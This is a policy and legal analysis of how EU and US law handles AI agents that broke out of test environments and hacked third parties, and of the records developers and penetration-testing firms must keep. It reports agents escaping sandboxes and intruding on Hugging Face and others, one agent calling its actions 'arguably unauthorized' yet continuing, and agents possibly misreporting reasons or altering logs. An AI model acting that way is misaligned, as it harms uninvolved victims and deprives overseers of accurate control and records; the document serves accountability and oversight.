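In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including, according to Uuk, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents may be the most useful, because outsiders know only about the cases that someone chose to disclose.

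Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the AI Office may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Several advocacy groups want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including evaluating the models itself, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

The Commission's power to fine developers began on August 2. The July break-ins happened before then, when developers already had duties under the Act, and it is uncertain whether the Commission can now fine a company for them. It has a stronger legal basis for fining a company that gives misleading answers to a request sent after August 2, because the Act makes giving such answers punishable in itself.

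Removal from the market would have no effect on a research model that was never placed on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a similar point to Soares: a developer can reply that it has already switched the model off and now uses another. He suggests that regulators instead use the companies' promises under the Code, perhaps to restrict models' internet access until the developer has solved a safety problem. Restricting access would fit the summer's cases much better, because nearly every break-in depended on an internet connection that somebody had failed to close or control.

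Staffing is the other constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find its first three cases. The Office could not repeat such a review for every large developer, so it will have to choose samples and rely on the companies for most of the evidence. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, money and expertise.

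### Why US hacking law fits badly

The main US statute on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. Prosecutors must therefore prove that the owner did not permit the access and that the defendant meant to gain it.

The first part is easy to prove in these cases, since Hugging Face never agreed to a test. The second is very hard, because OpenAI's staff intended their models to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face, and no employee seems to have wanted what the model did. Prosecutors can't charge the model itself, because it is not a person. Fischer and Presta conclude that the companies mostly bear no responsibility when agents break out in this way.

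An agent that exceeds its user's instructions hasn't necessarily exceeded its authorised access, which the computer's owner grants. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database that his job let him use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the phrase covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts that are open.

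Suppose an accountant gives an agent her login for a supplier's website and tells it to download last year's invoices and nothing else. The agent also reads a price list that her account can open. It has ignored her instructions, but the supplier's system allowed the access, so there is probably no offence. If the agent instead finds an administrator's password and uses it to enter a closed section, the access is clearly unauthorised, but the accountant did not intend it, so nobody has committed the offence.

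The agents' written reasoning may not fill the gap. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. If an employee had written that in an email, it would be valuable evidence for a prosecutor. But an American company usually becomes guilty of a crime through the acts and intentions of people who work for it, and current law gives no clear basis for treating a model as one of them.

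What the staff knew is a better basis for proving intent. The case becomes much stronger if engineers see an agent inside another company's server and let it run because the results are interesting. OpenAI's warning of June 27 concerned activity in its own network, so ignoring it looks like carelessness about what might follow, which is not enough for this offence.

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue in *When AI Agents Attack* (2026) that frameworks built around identifiable human attackers are already under strain. Their example is Moltbook, an online platform for agents, where about 17,000 people ran 1.5 million agents. Even if one of those people told an agent to break into a bank, investigators would first have to find out whose agent it was.

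### Negligence

A victim that has lost at least $5,000 within a year can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But it must still prove intent, and the statute expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software. Ordinary negligence is the more promising claim. The victim must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage that the law compensates.

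American courts sometimes use a formula under which reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose live monitoring of a test costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a break-in from 3% to 1%, and a break-in would cause $20 million in damage. The monitoring saves an expected 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000, which is more than it costs, so a developer that leaves it out is probably negligent. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but the two sides would argue about the same quantities.

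OpenAI's own account would help a plaintiff. The company already monitored many of its models' written reasoning but did not do so in this test. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI could argue that it had tested the closed environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That defence is weaker for the break-in than for the first escape, because by July some staff had already seen agents get out.

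Anthropic's first three cases did less damage, but negligence may be easier to prove in them because somebody only had to check whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic says careful checks of every connection, or live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A court would also have to divide the blame between Anthropic and Irregular, and in many states it would reduce the damages if the victim had used weak passwords.

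A bigger obstacle is that most US states do not let a person recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. A company that pays engineers for three weeks of repairs has lost money but may have suffered no physical damage, and courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. Hugging Face could therefore recover nothing even if it proved that OpenAI was careless.

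A victim might not have to prove carelessness if a court accepts that testing a hacking model is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. People who carry out such activities are often liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. The argument is weaker if harm is rare. In Anthropic's review, only six of the 141,006 runs led to a real intrusion, though the proportion may be higher in tests with stronger models and harder tasks.

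These questions may not reach a court for some time. OpenAI helped Hugging Face with its defences and gave it access to models with fewer restrictions, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for the collaboration. A small business that OpenAI didn't want as a partner would have more reason to sue, but would find it harder to fund a lawsuit.

### Consumer protection and product liability

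Under US consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices even if the company did not intend to hack anyone. A developer that tells customers its tests cannot reach the internet, without having checked, may be deceiving them. According to Fischer and Presta, six large AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and to audits. If a company publicly makes such a promise and breaks it, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

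Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Harm to patients whose records an escaped agent has copied could meet this test, since they could not protect themselves. The law is less useful to Hugging Face, which needs compensation rather than an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, although some state attorneys general can under their own laws.

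The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require the victim to prove carelessness. But only individuals can claim, for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally, so a company whose servers an agent has ruined cannot. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether a developer whose agent escaped need only say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether officials should examine what the developer did to prevent it. Examining the developer's precautions is better, because every developer could truthfully say that it didn't want the escape.

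The Commission proposed but later withdrew another law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that a developer's fault caused their loss. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for such a law and discusses with Benifei the gaps that the withdrawal left. The summer's cases show why evidence matters, since two of Anthropic's victims did not know that anyone had entered their systems. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns companies with high-risk systems that failing to report may lead affected users to bring civil claims.

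### The SAFE AI Act's answer

Under the SAFE AI Act's proposed liability for models' unintended actions, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's models caused its loss, but not that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

The argument for this rule is that the developer chooses the test, the safeguards and the model's training, while the victim often doesn't know that the test is happening. A developer that expects to pay for break-ins will spend more on preventing them. It would also have a financial reason to look for incidents early, because a month-long intrusion usually costs more than a day-long one.

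Developers can object that they don't fully control how their models are set up and used. If the accountant's agent breaks into her supplier's system, part of the fault may lie with the company that built the agent's scaffolding, or with the accountant if she gave it far more access than it needed. A rule that always made the developer pay the full amount would make everyone else less careful. Congress could let the developer recover a share from the others at fault, so that the victim still has one company to sue.

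The word "unintended" will need a careful definition. When a criminal uses prompt injection to make somebody's agent attack a third company, the criminal intends the attack, but the developer and the user do not. If the rule covers only what no human intended, the victim can claim only against the criminal, who will probably be impossible to find. Freely downloadable models are another difficulty because their developers would have to insure against the acts of copies they do not control. Some developers might stop publishing their models, which could be good or bad depending on how dangerous the models are.

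The draft would also need to define which losses are recoverable. If it keeps the ordinary rule on financial loss, a company in Hugging Face's position might still recover very little.

### Leniency for victims

In a statement on November 13, a White House task force on AI said it wants regulators to be lenient with organisations that suffer AI-powered attacks, according to Uren (2026) in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*. The leniency would last for at least 12 months.

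The task force gave two reasons. AI has changed the risks, so regulators' earlier standards "may be outdated". Strict enforcement could also have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing", because a company that expects a fine has a reason to stay silent. Suppose a clinic installs every patch within 30 days, which was good practice a year ago, but an attacker's model exploits a flaw on the third day. If the clinic fears an investigation, it may tell as few people as possible, and other clinics will not learn about the attack in time.

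Uren agrees that it would be perverse to punish victims for security settings that were appropriate last year, but he criticises the plan for giving them relief without encouraging them to adapt. For example, he would like regulators to give organisations more freedom to experiment with using AI to defend themselves.

The plan should also limit who gets leniency. Several of the summer's break-ins relied on weak or exposed passwords, which were bad practice long before AI. Without a limit, a company that never changed its default password would be treated as leniently as the clinic. Regulators could reserve leniency for organisations that report promptly and had taken basic precautions. They would also need to define an AI-powered attack, since a victim often can't tell whether a person or an agent guessed its password and has an incentive to blame the agent.

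The statement only encourages federal agencies to hold back. It can't stop a state attorney general from investigating the clinic or patients from suing it, so the clinic's lawyers may still advise it to say little. It also doesn't cover the developers whose agents break in. GovAI has proposed trying a similar protection, or safe harbour, for developers in return for early and candid reports. Developers have more to hide than most victims, so the offer might bring out more new information. But if the safe harbour also blocked claims for compensation, victims would have to cover their own losses.

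## Records and inventories that developers and deployers must keep

A developer can report a break-in only if it has a record of what its agents did. Anthropic found its models' first three break-ins only because it had kept the records of old tests. Under EU rules, developers of the most capable models are expected to keep detailed records, some for ten years. California and New York mostly require developers to publish documents, and have few rules on keeping the supporting evidence. A firm that runs a hacking agent but did not develop it has almost no record-keeping duties under AI law, though it has several under data protection and cybersecurity law.

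### Technical documentation under the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and keep it up to date, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The documentation must cover how the developer trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation. The AI Office and national authorities can request it, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

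The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page reproduces the minimum contents. For any model, these include its intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture, where its training data came from, and how much computing power and energy it took. The developer of a model with systemic risk must add a detailed description of its evaluations, including the criteria, results and method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing.

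The annex does not mention hacking. This hardly matters for Heron, the imaginary model from Lyon, because a developer that follows the Code must test such a model for offensive cyber capabilities and record the results. It matters more for a smaller model, whose documentation can be complete without mentioning hacking if the developer never tested for it.

Article 53 sets no period for keeping old versions of the technical documentation. Under Article 54, the European representative of a developer outside the EU must keep a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market. The Act sets no such period for developers based in the EU, whose ten-year period comes from the Code instead.

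The developer must also give firms that build AI systems on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, though it may protect its trade secrets. The minimum contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page include the model's tasks, its licence and the technical means of integrating it, but not evaluation results. The security firm in Porto that built the penetration-testing agent Ferret on Heron might therefore learn how to connect the model without learning how often it broke into a simulated network. The firm would do well to ask for those results in its contract. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen such gaps in knowledge between the companies that make a model, those that build systems on it and those that use the systems.

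### What signatories of the Code must keep

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to keeping four descriptions for at least ten years after a model with systemic risk reaches the market. They cover the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems as far as the developer knows, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards. If Heron comes out in March 2027, its developer must keep these descriptions until at least March 2037. Stolen or published copies of Heron's weights could still be running then, even though the model will probably be obsolete.

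Signatories to the Code must keep information on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. A note written in 2028 about a 2026 break-in must therefore be kept until at least 2033. According to the Code's recitals, developers need to start collecting information before an incident occurs because, by the time they learn of one, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

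The rule on recording decisions is weaker. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but the Code sets no retention period for these records and lets signatories wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. Suppose a tester at the Lyon company thought Heron too dangerous to release and the head of research disagreed. The Model Report must justify the final decision, but it need not describe the disagreement. A company that compiles this history only after a break-in will be tempted to make its decisions look better than they were.

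Every update to the safety framework or the Model Report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. At least once a year after release, the developer must check whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses. The AI Office receives updated Model Reports within five business days, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

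The framework must also show who is responsible for what. The Code names four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each: a board committee oversees the management of risk, the head of research or product owns the risk, a chief risk officer monitors it, and an internal auditor gives assurance that the whole process works. The risk officer must not also run research or product development. After a break-in, investigators would know from this record whom to question first. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) finds that this part of the commitment most needs clarification and offers developers a detailed checklist.

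Developers should have most of this ready. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, reads the Office's August 2026 requests as a sign that it expects the documentation to exist already. National authorities may find it harder to get. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories provide their model documentation to the AI Office, which can request it on a national authority's behalf when this is strictly necessary for the authority's work.

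The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes further powers that an amending law of July 2026 gave the Office. The Office can order a company to retain all data and documents the Office needs to check compliance, and its inspectors can enter the company's premises in the EU and copy records. With some exceptions, these powers apply where the same company made both the model and the AI system built on it. If the Lyon company sold its own hacking agent, the Office could order it to stop deleting that agent's logs. The Office could not give the Porto firm the same order under these powers, because the firm built Ferret on someone else's model.

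### What California and New York make developers retain

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published framework and reports to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to the text archived by AGORA, the developer must then describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act's rules on publishing and reporting set no other retention period.

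The act's five-year retention rule covers only information that developers redact from their reports. Suppose a developer's model broke into a simulated bank in nine of ten attempts. If the developer includes this result in its report and redacts it, it must keep the original sentence for five years. If it writes only that the model "showed significant capability in simulated attacks", it has redacted nothing, so the rule doesn't require it to keep the result. The act also doesn't require developers to keep the raw logs of their tests, which investigators would need to find an unnoticed break-in.

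California's public records law does not apply to developers' incident reports or to their summaries of risks from internal use, so the public will see little of what developers send to the state. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents without naming anyone.

New York's RAISE Act copies California's five-year rule and will apply it from January 1, 2027. It also tries to copy California's exemption from public disclosure, but the New York State Senate's text seems to contain an error. The text exempts internal-use assessments under section 1421, whereas the duty to send them to the state is in section 1422. California puts that duty in the same section as its publication rules, so New York's drafters may have copied the cross-reference without adjusting it. A journalist could argue that the summaries are open to the public, but a court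 would more likely follow the drafters' obvious intention to keep them confidential.

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming the developer, its offices, three contacts and its owners, down to a 5% share if the company is privately held. The statement does not list models, agents or test results. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers removed an early requirement to hire outside auditors, so nobody will routinely check that a developer has kept the material it redacted.

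### Export records

Exporters have had to keep records since long before AI. US rules require them to keep the documents on a controlled export for five years, usually from the export or the end of the transaction, whichever is later. The EU's Regulation 2021/821 also requires five years, from the end of the calendar year of the export. EU records must describe the item, name the recipient and, if the exporter knows it, state the end use.

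If Ferret counts as controlled intrusion software and the Porto firm sends a copy to a testing company in Brazil in February 2027, the firm must keep its records of the export until the end of 2032. If it instead runs Ferret on its own servers for the Brazilian company, it may have no export to record. Export records can help investigators find out who received a hacking tool, but they rarely show how the recipient used it.

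### Logs and registration of high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. A public authority must also check that the system is registered in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't.

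These duties start on December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The July law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not Section 5, which contains the duty to register. On a literal reading, that duty has applied since August 2, 2026. It has no practical effect yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, which is postponed.

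The lawmakers also considered abolishing registration for systems that belong to a listed area, such as hiring, but that their makers consider harmless enough to be exempt. EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, a campaign page from a digital rights network, reports that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals objected. Makers must still register these systems and name the exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they offer the systems.

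None of this normally applies to a hacking agent, because penetration testing is not on the high-risk list. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, not on how well Ferret hacks. The Act's definition, in the version marked up by Osborne Clarke, bases that purpose on the maker's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The firm also doesn't have to register Ferret as exempt, because it was never in a listed area.

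A harder case is an agent that a water company permanently installs in its control system to look for intruders, and that can shut down a pump when it finds one. Safety components of the water supply are on the list. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, but under the July law an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That test is in an article, which outranks a recital, so this agent may well need logs from December 2027.

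### Records under cybersecurity law

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive on the security of important services, fills part of the gap. It covers hospitals, energy and water suppliers, and companies that provide security services, such as penetration testing, to other organisations. Member states apply it through their own laws, and it generally leaves out small companies. It would normally cover a testing firm with 60 employees, but probably not one with 12 employees and a modest turnover.

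A 2024 Commission regulation under the directive requires digital and security companies to keep an up-to-date inventory of their equipment and software, log activity on their networks, and protect the logs against tampering. The companies decide how long to keep the logs. The regulation has no special rules for agents, so the Porto firm could list the server Ferret runs on without recording which model Ferret uses or which passwords it holds. If Ferret broke into a stranger's network, the firm's ordinary logs might record a lot of outgoing traffic but little about the reason for it.

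### The US government's list of AI uses

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB, and publish a version of it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement, and the memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

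The list should therefore include an agent that looks for flaws in the Agriculture Department's public websites, but not one that a military unit uses to break into foreign networks. There are good reasons to keep the military agent off a public website, but they do not rule out a classified list for the congressional committees that oversee such work. The public inventory also describes uses rather than individual agents, so it can show that a department tests its websites with AI, but not how many agents the department ran at a given time or what they could reach.

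### Registers of agents

Voluntary standards involve somewhat more record-keeping. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is expected to document the data, tools, computing power and people that its AI systems depend on. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations have a way to inventory their AI systems and resource it according to their risk priorities. Neither sets a fixed retention period.

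Researchers have also started to catalogue agents from outside. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use. Such a catalogue would have one entry for Ferret as a product, however many copies of it were running. To trace a break-in, investigators need an entry for each running agent. It should give:

- the person or company responsible for it;
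- the exact model and scaffolding;
- the tools and passwords it may use;
- the agent that created it, if any;
- the time at which its permission ends.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering even short-lived agents from their creation. A company can do this by requiring registration for access to its systems. Suppose Ferret starts thirty helper agents for an hour. The company's login system gives each one a temporary identity linked to Ferret and to the current test, and a helper without an identity cannot use any tools. This makes registration automatic, at least for agents that depend on the company's own systems.

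A national register would be much harder to run. On Moltbook, the online platform for agents, each person had 88 agents on average. Most entries in such a register would soon be out of date, criminals would not register, and anyone who stole a copy would learn which tools each organisation uses. It seems better to require companies to keep their own registers and hand over the relevant entries after an incident. Websites could still check agents' identities without a central list. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent that cannot prove whom it works for.

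### The duties side by side

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act) | Developers of general-purpose models | No period in Article 53; 10 years for a foreign developer's EU representative | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for firms that build on a model (AI Act) | Developers of general-purpose models | No stated period | Those firms |
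| Descriptions of evaluations and safeguards (EU Code) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | At least 10 years after release | AI Office, on request |
| Safety framework and Model Reports (EU Code) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | No stated period | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Incident records (EU Code) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | At least 5 years | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
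| Redacted parts of published documents (SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027) | Frontier developers | 5 years | Nobody routinely |
| Summaries of internal-use risks (SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027) | Large frontier developers, which send them to the state | No stated period | State officials and bodies they share them with |
| Disclosure statement (RAISE Act from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Renewed at least every 2 years | New York's new office |
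| Export records (US and EU) | Exporters of controlled items | 5 years | Export authorities |
| Logs of high-risk systems (AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers, and the systems' makers | At least 6 months | Supervisory authorities |
| EU database entry (AI Act) | Makers of listed systems; public bodies that use them | No stated period | Mostly public, with restricted sections for police and border uses |
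| Asset inventory and network logs (NIS2 rules) | Digital and security companies, except most small ones | A period the company sets | National cybersecurity authority |
| List of AI uses (M-25-21) | US federal agencies, with national security exceptions | Updated yearly | Budget office; a public version |
| AI management records (ISO/IEC 42001) | Companies that choose the standard | A period the company sets | Its auditors |

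### The record file of a penetration test

Suppose the Porto firm has 60 employees, enough for NIS2 to cover it, and tested the public hospital's network on the weekend of November 28, 2026. Its file on the test might read as follows.

- Client authorisation (required by law): The hospital's director signed on November 16 and the outside laboratory on November 18. Both permissions ran from 8 a.m. on Saturday to 8 p.m. on Sunday.
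- Permitted targets (good practice): The list has 212 addresses, with the name of the employee who confirmed who controls each one. It leaves out medical devices connected to patients. At 7:40 a.m. on Saturday a tester tried a forbidden address, and the gateway blocked it.
- Model version (good practice): Ferret 2.4 ran on Heron 1.3, in the version for vetted security firms. Neither changed during the test.
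- Tool permissions (good practice): Ferret could scan systems and read configuration files alone. It needed approval to use an exploit or a discovered password. It could not send email or change the gateway or the log.
- Action log (required in part): The log has 4,318 entries, each with the time, the target, the tool and the result. The NIS2 rules require the firm to log its network, but not to record each step an agent takes.
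- Approvals (good practice): Ferret made 23 requests, and the file names the tester who answered each. In request 9, Ferret had found a password and wanted to try it on a server outside the list. The tester refused because the server belonged to a supplier.
- Personal data (required by law): Ferret opened a folder with 140 patient records. The firm told the hospital the same day and deleted its copies on December 4.
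- Flaws found and their disclosure (required in part): The test found seven flaws. Six were mistakes in the hospital's own settings, which the firm explained to the hospital on Sunday evening. The seventh was in a commercial product, and the firm reported it to the maker on Monday.

The law does not prescribe a form for every item marked as required. Entering a computer without permission is a crime, but criminal law does not require the permission to be in writing. The firm needs a written contract under the GDPR because Ferret may handle patient data on the hospital's behalf. The firm must also record the kinds of processing it does for the hospital, and delete or return the data when the work is over.

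The firm's disclosure duties are the least certain item. Its contract requires it to tell the hospital about the flaws, and it is good practice to tell the product's maker too. Portugal's December 2025 reform of its cybercrime law also appears to require testers to report flaws to the national cybersecurity centre, even when the owner has agreed to the test. The firm should ask a lawyer before assuming that the hospital's consent exempts it from reporting.

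Recording the model version matters because a model can improve sharply between two versions with the same name, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. If the Lyon company had updated Heron on Saturday night, Ferret might have been able to do something on Sunday that it could not do on Saturday. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether the model or the hospital's defences had changed.

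The action log should come from the gateway and the tools, not from Ferret's account, because an agent may misreport its reasons or alter a log it can reach. The firm should still save what Ferret wrote while working, since this may show whether the agent realised it was exceeding its permission.

Most of the entries that would help explain a break-in, such as the targets, tool permissions and approvals, are not required by any law. Lawmakers could require them for any agent sold for penetration testing, since such agents are easy to identify from their advertising. That rule would not cover a booking assistant that attacked someone by accident. A broader rule could cover every agent that can run commands on a network, but it would burden thousands of companies whose agents never do any harm. Starting with penetration-testing agents seems reasonable.

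### When the log becomes a guide for attackers

A thief who stole the file would have a tested route through the hospital's network. Ferret probably failed hundreds of times before it found a way in, and the thief could use the log to avoid repeating those failures. The list of flaws would show what the hospital had not yet repaired. Even the refused request would help, because the thief would learn from it that a certain password might open a supplier's server.

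The danger grows with the retention period. If the firm does 50 tests a year and keeps every file for five years, it holds files from 250 tests at any time. With a six-month limit, it holds files from 25. It could also delete the details of each flaw once the client has repaired it and the firm has checked the repair. If repair and checking take three months on average, the firm has usable details from only about 12 tests.

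Deleting everything early, though, would destroy the evidence of intrusions that nobody has noticed yet. The firm can avoid most of this conflict by splitting the file. It can keep the authorisation, targets, model version, approvals and a bare log of times, tools and addresses for several years. It can put the exploits and the details of unrepaired flaws in a separate encrypted store that two people must open together, and delete them after the repair. It doesn't need to store a discovered password, only a note that the password worked.

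The firm can compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do, and give it to the hospital on the day of the test so that the firm can later show that nobody has altered the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the flaws. The bare log is still sensitive because it lists 212 of the hospital's systems, but it would help an attacker much less than a working route would.

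Copies held elsewhere are easier to overlook. If Heron runs on the Lyon company's servers, everything Ferret sends to the model passes through them, and the company may keep it for a while to look for misuse. A company that has no contract with the hospital would then hold a record of the hospital's security flaws. The firm should find out how long the developer keeps this material and tell the hospital before the test. It could ask the developer to keep nothing, but that would make it harder for the developer to notice a thief using the firm's account.

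Regulators also collect such material. The samples of inputs and outputs that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office may include working exploits, and a developer is not allowed to redact them just because they are dangerous. The Act requires the Office to keep the samples confidential, but an intruder could still steal them. If the exploits work on real software that nobody has patched, the Office's archive would start to resemble the store of unpatched flaws that critics of China's reporting rules worry about. A developer can reduce this risk by reporting the flaws to the software's maker before sending the samples, or by testing on flaws that everyone has already patched.

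Logs of thousands of successful intrusions would also be good training material for another model, even after the flaws are repaired. Even a testing firm that deletes each client's details on time should therefore check that nobody has saved the full logs elsewhere to improve the next version of its agent.
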